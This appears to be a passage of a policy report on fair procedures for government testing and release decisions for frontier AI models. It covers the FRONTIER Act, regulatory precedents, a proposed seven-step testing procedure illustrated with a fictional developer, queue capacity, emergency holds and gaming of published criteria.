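| Who hears appeals | The Secretary, on provisional orders (§8(j)); no provision on verifiers' findings | — | — |
| Conflict rules for testers | Independence from the industry (§3(c)); no financial ties between auditor and client (§4(c)) | — | — |
| Court review | Final orders only, apart from some constitutional claims (§8(k)) | — | — |
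| Small developers | No compulsory audit below the size thresholds (§2) | — | No exemption in the September proposal |
| Open-weight developers | Same rules; releasing a model's weights can require a new risk assessment (§2(20)) | — | — |

General administrative law would fill some of the gaps in the FRONTIER column. An agency that refuses a written application must normally explain why, at least briefly, and a rejected verifier could probably challenge the refusal in court. The bill also treats open-weight models differently from the administration's unpublished framework, which reportedly leaves them out.

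### When the powers would begin

All three proposals are a long way from taking effect. LegiScan's *US HB9925* shows that House leaders referred FRONTIER to two committees and that it was still pending before one of them, Energy and Commerce, in September. Three Republicans and two Democrats sponsor the bill. Beyer said in November that the SAFE sponsors were still seeking advice on their text. Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, would have to be reintroduced in the next one.

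If FRONTIER became law on March 1, 2027, the Secretary could issue emergency orders that day, because section 8 has no start date. The rules for frameworks and verifiers would be due within 180 days, by August 28, after public comment. The summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) lists three sets of regulations with this deadline. Large developers would need their frameworks, registrations and first auditors by March 1, 2028.

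Verification could come much later, because the duty to hire a verifier starts one year after the Under Secretary first licenses one that has room for a client. If that licence came on December 1, 2027, the duty would start on December 1, 2028 for companies that were already very large. The bill sets no date for the first licence and no deadline for deciding on applications, so the duty would never begin if the Under Secretary licensed nobody.

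For at least the first six months, the government might have the power to stop a model without published standards for deciding which models were dangerous. Waiting for the standards before granting the power would leave the government without it if a dangerous model appeared early. Congress could avoid both problems by setting earlier expiry dates for emergency orders issued before the standards were ready.

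### The argument over capture

In November, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed his own legislation in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The legislation would require frontier laboratories to assess their risks, accept outside testing and admit evaluators. It would also let the government block risky training, and make laboratories wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause. Axios reported in December that Sacks had called the plan "regulatory capture".

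Sacks has a point. A government power to block training could become the control over entry that Stigler thought established firms want, because a newcomer would have to persuade officials to let it build a model as strong as those the leaders already sell.

But the waiting period would mainly affect the laboratory with the strongest model, which might be Anthropic, and would give its rivals time to catch up. A company trying to protect its lead would be unlikely to choose that rule. Since June's export letter, Anthropic also has a more direct interest in clear legislation. That interest is selfish too, but clear legislation would also benefit other developers.

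OpenAI's support for FRONTIER raises the same suspicion. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reported in September that Chris Lehane, the company's chief global affairs officer, had endorsed the independent audits at a meeting with lawmakers. OpenAI had never before backed a federal requirement for outside assessment, and it supported only parts of the bill. Audits cost OpenAI little and may reassure its customers. They may also be a good idea, but a company's support for a rule is poor evidence of whether the rule is good.

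The sponsors reply mainly by pointing to the size thresholds. Representative Scott Franklin, a Republican sponsor, argued in a statement released by the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte that tying coverage to heavy spending on AI would let smaller innovators build products instead of dealing with federal red tape. This is persuasive on the cost of audits. The smallest company in the "large" category spends about $333 million a year on AI development, so even a $5 million annual audit would add only about 1.5% to that spending, and companies below that line would not be required to pay for an audit.

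The thresholds don't help a small developer that wants to be tested. Suppose a hospital chain decides to buy only from companies with a report from a licensed verifier. The very large developers will have one because the law requires it. But no verifier has to accept Halden as a client, and the verifiers' best clients will be companies that face penalties of $1 million a day if they aren't audited. Halden wouldn't have to pay for an audit, but it could lose the sale because it has no report.

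## What the cases have in common, and a procedure built from them

Under the FRONTIER Act, no verifier would have to test the model made by Halden, the small fictional developer. Most of the gatekeepers in earlier sections leave similar gaps, and the table compares ten of these gatekeepers against the safeguards.

| Gatekeeper's decision | Criteria | Clock | Written reasons | Conflict rules | Appeal | Court review |
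|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export letter to Anthropic, June 2026 | None published | None | Statutes cited, no facts | General ethics law | To a subordinate of the signatory | Very narrow |
| Request to OpenAI over GPT-5.6 | None published | None | None | General ethics law | None | Probably none |
| Unpublished US framework | Secret | 30 days' access, then nothing stated | Unknown | Unknown | No sign of one | Probably none |
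| Ordinary export licence | Published, with wide room for policy | 90 days, with pauses and no default | Yes, as far as secrecy allows | General ethics law | To the head of the same bureau | Very narrow |
| FCC comparative hearings | Vague, then a points formula | None | Yes | Weak in the 1950s, stricter now | Examiner recommends, commissioners decide | Full |
| ASME's boiler ruling, 1971 | Published code, disputed wording | None | One short letter | Weak until the lawsuit | To the same subcommittee | Antitrust, years later |
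| Pentagon's designation of Anthropic | Broad statute | None for the Pentagon | Seen only after suing | Let a negotiator assess the risk | Chance to reply, which Anthropic says it never got | Yes, and two courts disagreed |
| Auditors under the September accord | None | For hiring only | Not required | Undefined | None | Private lawsuits only |
| EU AI Office | Published | None for the Office | Yes | Outside experts independent of developers | Commission reconsiders its own designation | EU Court of Justice |
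| FRONTIER Act emergency order (July text) | "Imminent" risk, loosely defined | Provisional order lapses within 45 days | Yes | General ethics law | To the Secretary who issued it | Mostly final orders only |

### Where the safeguards give way

The cases are weakest on time limits. Only the FRONTIER bill both limits how long officials may take and settles what happens when they run out of time. Some limits are only targets. The FCC calls its 180-day timetable for reviewing station transfers a goal, and its Skydance review took about ten months. Where Congress sets no deadline, the Administrative Procedure Act requires only that an agency act "within a reasonable time", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Agency Delay*. Officials can also pause a review for reasons that no rule lists. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Bombarded With Questions, Export Licensing Backlog Amid Policy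 Review* (2025) reported that in February 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security had put licence applications on hold and hoped that processing would recover as political appointees arrived.

Vague criteria do harm before any decision is made. If a licence depends on the "public interest", or a release depends on a model not being too "Mythos-like", no document can prove that an applicant qualifies, so the applicant's best move is to talk to the person deciding. Richard Mack's old friend did this in Miami, Jensen Huang did it over the H20 chip, and Sam Altman did it over GPT-5.6. Only the first conversation led to a criminal trial, and the other two may have been perfectly proper, but in all three cases no written rule could settle the matter. The Cato Institute complained in July that nobody knew what had made the summer's models too dangerous to release, or what would make them safe enough.

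Appeals tend to return to whoever made the first decision. This saves effort because that person already knows the file, but they must admit a mistake to reverse a refusal. Court review is the usual remedy and exists in some form in most of the cases, but it is slow, and judges defer to the decision-maker on questions of danger. A developer whose model will be out of date within a year is better served by three independent reviewers who must answer within three weeks than by a right to sue.

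### Seven steps

The procedure below assumes a government testing centre with legal power to hold back a dangerous model. Congress may take a while to create one. In mid-September, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that none of the eleven had reached the House floor. Meanwhile, a voluntary centre could adopt everything in the procedure except the hold. If it did so by binding regulation rather than a policy note, American courts would generally make it follow its own rules until it formally changed them.

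**Admission rules.** The centre publishes which models it tests, what a developer must submit, how it allocates places, and what follows from each result. It describes the threshold in words and adds a number that developers can check. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, points out that export rules have done this for decades, publishing figures such as the bit length of encryption while the government kept its assessment methods classified. Further training can change what a model does without using much more computing power, so the number can only be a screen, and the description decides whether a model meets the threshold. A developer that is still unsure can ask the centre, which answers within 14 days, the time limit for classifying an exporter's product in BIS's *Application Processing, Issuance, and Denial*.

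Every developer signs the same published agreement. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends settling access, information security, evaluators' independence and legal protection in advance, partly because a developer might otherwise cut off access after an awkward finding. A standard form also lets Halden see whether Google got better terms.

**Completeness check.** The centre has seven days to send one list of everything missing from the application. If it sends nothing, the application counts as complete. Later questions don't stop the clock unless Halden takes more than five days to answer them. Developers need a constraint too, since they could start the clock with an empty application. The FCC addressed this in 2010 by requiring certain petitions to be complete when filed.

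The centre sets the order of the queue by sorting applications into published risk bands, using facts that are hard to fake, and drawing lots within each band. It reserves one slot in five for developers it has never tested, and releases that slot to others if no newcomer is waiting. The maximum wait is 28 days, after which the centre must pay a recognised outside laboratory to do the evaluation. The Federation of American Scientists has suggested federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as assessors. They already have secure facilities, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on developers' fees.

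The test lasts up to 21 days, and everyone in the band gets the same conditions, including the same number of attempts. Staff with a stake in any developer take no part in the testing or the drafting. In the ASME case, the conflict of interest did much of its harm during drafting. Anyone who discusses the application privately with the centre's officials must file a public summary within two business days, as many visitors to the FCC must.

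**A reasoned decision.** The centre has 14 days. It shows Halden its draft findings first, because *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends giving companies a set point at which to correct factual errors and supply evidence that the auditors missed. The decision must come from a fixed list. De Mooy proposes five outcomes: proceed, proceed with conditions, limited deployment, a bounded delay to gather more evidence, or restriction under a named legal authority. The centre gives reasons that connect the results to the published criteria, summarises any secret evidence, and tells Halden what would change the decision.

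Halden has seven days to file an internal appeal, in writing and free of charge. A panel of three decides within 21 days. None of the three worked on the case or reports to anyone who did, and they can call for the files of other developers in the same band. Any hold stays in force during the appeal. BIS's *Appeals and Judicial Review* provides some of this independence by letting a Commerce Department employee from outside the bureau help with an appeal, but the Under Secretary still decides.

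**Court.** The law gives a developer with a complete application a right to a decision by a fixed date, and silence past that date counts as a decision a judge can review. Without this rule, Halden would have little to bring before a judge at the start of the process, because it has lost no property, legal right or reputation. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025), a paper on licensing AI models, warns that the government must define clearly when developers gain a legal interest in their models. Here, the interest in a timely decision begins when the application is complete.

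### Halden's application, on time and late

Halden has trained a model that is good at finding software flaws, and the published facts put the model in the top risk band. Halden applies on Tuesday, February 2, 2027. In the middle column, everyone uses exactly the time allowed, and in the right-hand column, the centre misses all its deadlines.

| Step | Limit | Everyone on time | Every deadline missed |
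|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness check | 7 days | February 9: complete | February 9: counts as complete |
| Place in the queue | 28 days | March 9: test starts | March 9: no team is free; an outside laboratory starts on March 23 |
| Test | 21 days | March 30: test ends | April 13: unfinished, and the file moves on with the results so far |
| Decision | 14 days | April 13: limited deployment | April 27: nothing, so the file goes to the centre's director |
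| Director | 7 days | Not needed | May 4: silence counts as a refusal |
| Halden appeals | 7 days | April 20 | May 11 |
| Panel decides | 21 days | May 11: appeal fails | June 1: silence, so the refusal lapses |
| Court | — | Open from May 11 | Open from May 4 |

When everyone is on time, the draft findings reach Halden on April 6. They show that the model broke into a practice network in four of ten attempts. Halden replies that the testers used an old version of its safeguards in two of those four. The centre checks its logs, cuts the figure to two, and on April 13 lets Halden sell to vetted customers while it repairs the remaining weakness.

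Halden has heard that a larger rival's model also scored two in ten and went on general sale, so it appeals. The panel checks the rival's file and finds that in both of the rival's break-ins the testers had supplied a password to see what would happen next, whereas Halden's model had broken in without help. The appeal fails 98 days after the application, and Halden knows why. Without the comparison, Halden and its investors would probably have gone on believing that the centre favoured the rival.

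The second version ends after 119 days. Missing every deadline delays Halden by three weeks, two because no team was free and one because the decision went to the director. The missed deadlines at the other steps add no delay, because the outcome of missing each one is set in advance.

The most serious objection to the procedure is that the second version also ends with a model from the top risk band on sale without anyone having cleared it.

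### What silence should mean

American drug law has tried both simple answers. Under the 1938 law, according to the Food and Drug Administration, a drug application took effect after 60 days unless the agency intervened. Merrell applied under that rule to sell thalidomide, a sedative that turned out to cause severe birth defects. WETA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey* (2026) recounts that supervisors gave the file to Kelsey, who had reviewed only one application before, because they expected no problems with a sleeping pill. She kept finding the application incomplete, and each time the 60 days began again, until reports of the defects arrived from Europe.

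The pause that worked in Kelsey's case was the kind that exporters complain about. When an application is approved unless someone objects, a reviewer who is worried but cannot yet prove anything has few other options. The model procedure removes this option because it allows only one completeness check, which lasts a week. It therefore has to offer an honest substitute, the "bounded delay to gather more evidence". A tester in Kelsey's position could use that delay openly, giving reasons and an end date.

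In 1962 Congress reversed the default, so that no one could market a drug until the FDA approved it. The FDA had 180 days, or as long as its review required. It is less certain than usually assumed that this change would have stopped thalidomide. The Cato Institute's *Two Thalidomide Disasters* quotes two drug researchers who thought it would not have, because the strain of rodent needed to reveal the damage was not in common use. If they are right, the delay protected American families, and testing alone would not have. AI tests also miss things, so extra time could help there too, but only if someone is learning during it, as doctors in Europe were.

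A second problem with automatic approval is that outsiders may be unable to challenge it in court. Verizon once asked the FCC to exempt its broadband services from several rules, under a statute that grants such a petition unless the agency denies it in time. One of the five seats was vacant and the commissioners split two to two, so the petition took effect. Competitors sued, but in *Sprint Nextel Corporation v. Federal Communications Commission* (2007) the D.C. Circuit held that it had nothing to review, because Congress had granted the petition and the Commission had done nothing. The judges acknowledged that this put "what may be the hardest cases" beyond their reach. In AI testing, a model that divided the centre's experts evenly would likewise go on sale with no written reasons, and a hospital that thought it dangerous could not challenge the clearance. Congress could avoid this by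 writing that a lapsed deadline counts as a decision of the agency, as the model procedure does. A judge could then review the clearance and, finding no reasons for it, send it back to the agency for some.

Leaving the default out of the law is not neutral either. *Statutory Hammers* (2026), a law journal article named after defaults that take effect when an agency fails to act, argues that without them inaction can look neutral while serving one side. The article concerns regulations, but the reasoning also applies to licences. In export licensing, the lack of a default favours whoever gains from delay.

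Escalating the file to a named official is a middle option between approval and refusal. It works because one identifiable person is now responsible for the delay, and that person usually has the authority that a nervous junior tester lacks. It fails if the last official in line has no deadline, as with the President in export licensing. Escalation therefore only postpones the choice between approval and refusal, and any scheme that uses it still needs a rule for what happens if the last official doesn't decide.

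Much of the difficulty goes away if the law treats silence about whether to test a model separately from silence about whether the developer may release it. Testing releases nothing to the public, so a late answer can safely count as a yes, and the worst result is a wasted slot. For release, the right default depends on how much damage a wrong release would do. De Mooy would default to release for every model and require the government to name a legal authority to keep a restriction. That seems right for the lower bands. For the top band, under the model procedure, an unanswered request goes first to the director, then becomes a refusal that Halden can appeal the same day, and then goes to a panel that must sign the refusal or let it lapse.

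By June 1, both the director and a panel have had the file and neither has signed anything, and the emergency power described below has been available throughout. Letting the refusal lapse at that point seems an acceptable risk with today's models, because the alternative lets officials block a company for good by ignoring it. Someone who thinks the next top-band model could kill thousands of people may reasonably want the refusal to stand until an official lifts it. But that rule would give the gatekeeper that power again, and it would need a judge who could order the panel to decide within days.

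### Why a deadline needs staff

Halden's 28-day limit on waiting is worth little if the centre is too busy to meet it. How busy it is can be worked out from four numbers:

load = (applications a year × weeks of team time per model) ÷ (teams × working weeks a year)

Suppose the centre has four teams that each work 50 weeks a year. A model occupies a team for five weeks, three for the test and two for the decision. The centre can then handle 40 models a year at most, and 30 applications give a load of 30 × 5 ÷ (4 × 50) = 0.75. It would be natural to expect no queue until the fortieth application. The standard formula for queues with several servers gives a different picture:

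| Applications a year | Load | Average wait for a team |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.50 | Less than half a week |
| 30 | 0.75 | 2½ weeks |
| 36 | 0.90 | 10 weeks |
| 38 | 0.95 | 22 weeks |
| 44 | 1.10 | No stable average; the backlog grows by four models a year |

Applications arrive in clumps. When the teams have spare capacity, they clear the backlog from a busy month during the next quiet one, but at a load of 0.95 there are hardly any quiet months, so backlogs last. The formula assumes that applications arrive at random and that some tests take much longer than others. If every test took exactly five weeks, the waits would be about half as long, but still roughly 11 weeks at 38 applications.

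A 28-day legal limit would not shorten that centre's queue. The centre could break the limit, pay outside laboratories, or shorten each test by doing less of it. The last option is the worst, and the annual report would present it as an improvement. By contrast, a fifth team would cut the average wait at 38 applications from 22 weeks to about two. Congress should therefore set the deadline and the budget together, and the centre should publish its load every quarter so that outsiders can see when long waits are likely.

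Ranking by risk moves the waiting from the top band to the bottom one and may leave the average wait about the same, so it doesn't solve the problem either.

CAISSI, formerly CAISI, has a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report. If each specialist and their computing power cost $400,000 a year, that budget would pay for 25 people, or five teams of five, with no money left for administrative staff. CAISSI's director was hired and fired within days in April, a successor resigned after a few months, and the centre had no permanent leader in November.

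Jake Taylor, who set up the centre, argues that the capacity to check AI systems is growing more slowly than the systems' abilities. In *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*, Taylor (2026) calls for public, standardised testing tools. In the formula, better tools reduce the weeks of team time per model, which helps as much as hiring. Halving the five weeks would cut the load at 38 applications from 0.95 to below 0.5.

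### Why numbers rarely prove bias

Suppose the centre receives applications from five established developers and five newcomers in its first year. It admits all five established developers but only two newcomers. Halden, one of the three newcomers it turned away, suspects favouritism.

Fisher's exact test, a standard check for small samples, gives the probability that chance alone would produce a result at least this lopsided. Suppose the centre had to admit seven developers and refuse three, and chose the refusals at random. There are 120 ways to pick three developers out of ten, and in ten of those all three are newcomers, so the probability is 10/120, or about 0.08. Researchers usually want a figure below 0.05 before they call a result significant, so the test would not flag even a centre that accepted every incumbent and refused most newcomers.

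One more refusal would change that, because the figure with only one newcomer admitted would be 5/210, about 0.02. An official who wanted to favour the incumbents without crossing the threshold could therefore admit a second newcomer. More data would also help, since ten developers in each group with the same proportions would bring the probability down to about 0.005. But a centre that sees ten first-time applicants a year would need two years to collect that much data, and Halden may have closed by then.

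A low figure wouldn't prove bias either, because newcomers may send weaker applications, or models that pose less risk and so deserve a lower place in the queue. The calculation can't be used to distinguish an unfair centre from one that ranks correctly, so a figure of 0.08 doesn't show that a centre is fair.

The proof has to come from the reasons and the files. Each file should record the date of every step, the facts that fixed the model's band, the names of everyone who worked on it, every outside contact, and the test logs. An appeal panel can then replace the imagined comparison of the name-swapping test with a real one, putting Halden's file beside an admitted rival's and looking for a difference that the published rules recognise. If the rival's application was missing the same document and the centre let it through, the two files are enough to show unequal treatment. The New York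 Stock Exchange could avoid that comparison in 1959 by refusing to give Harold Silver its reasons.

Statistics can still show when a closer look is needed. De Mooy asks for annual unclassified figures on the models reviewed, how long each review took and how it ended. These should include pending applications, since averages of finished cases can hide one that has stalled. The Associated Press report noted that CAISSI had stopped publishing its research, so for now there is little data to work with.

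### Urgent dangers

Officials can't spend 70 days on a model that is already helping someone break into hospitals, so the ordinary steps should not apply to such a case. An emergency power should let one named official stop a release, or suspend a model already on sale, within hours.

Holds should expire automatically, and under the model procedure each lasts 14 days. The official who signs a hold must write down the facts behind it that day and give the developer as much of this as secrecy allows. A different official can renew the hold once, for another 14 days, on evidence gathered since the first. After that only a judge can extend it. The developer can go to court from the first day, which the July text of the FRONTIER Act mostly would not allow while an order is provisional. The procedure should also include De Mooy's proposal for prompt public notice of any restriction and its basis,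 and a public log of holds, which would show whether the centre was using the power routinely.

Under a 14-day limit, a hold signed on June 12, 2026 would have expired on June 26. Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic again that day, to allow a limited release of Mythos 5. Keeping Fable 5 offline until July 1 would have required a second official and new written facts. The government might well have met those requirements, since it could have cited Anthropic's ongoing work on its new safeguard.

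Expiry works badly for open-weight models, because a developer can't recall published weights if the danger proves real after the hold has ended, whereas a company that sells access to a model can switch it off. For open-weight models, the hold should continue until a judge rules, provided the government asks for a ruling within the first 14 days. This treats open developers more harshly than closed ones, but they can read the reason in advance.

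### Gaming the criteria

The other common objection is that developers can learn from published criteria what to imitate. This happened with the FCC's points formula, which produced station owners who qualified only on paper. There are two kinds of gaming, and they need different responses.

A developer can train its model on the test, so the rules should be public but the questions secret, a distinction Protect Democracy drew in its lawsuit. The questions also need protection from the developers whose models answer them. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that companies promise not to view, keep or train on the test material without the auditors' consent. It also suggests planting canary data, which are marked passages that serve no other purpose. If a later model recognises one, the developer has probably trained on the test.

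A developer can also stay just outside the rules, for instance by training a model with slightly less computing power than the threshold. Keeping the threshold secret would make this harder, but it would also leave honest developers unsure whether to come forward. It would be better for the centre to test some randomly chosen models from below the threshold every year. If several turned out to be as capable as models above it, the centre would have evidence for moving the threshold, and developers would gain less from stopping just short of it. The random picks should follow the same rule as the other applicants, and the centre should draw them in public so that officials cannot choose which small developers to investigate.
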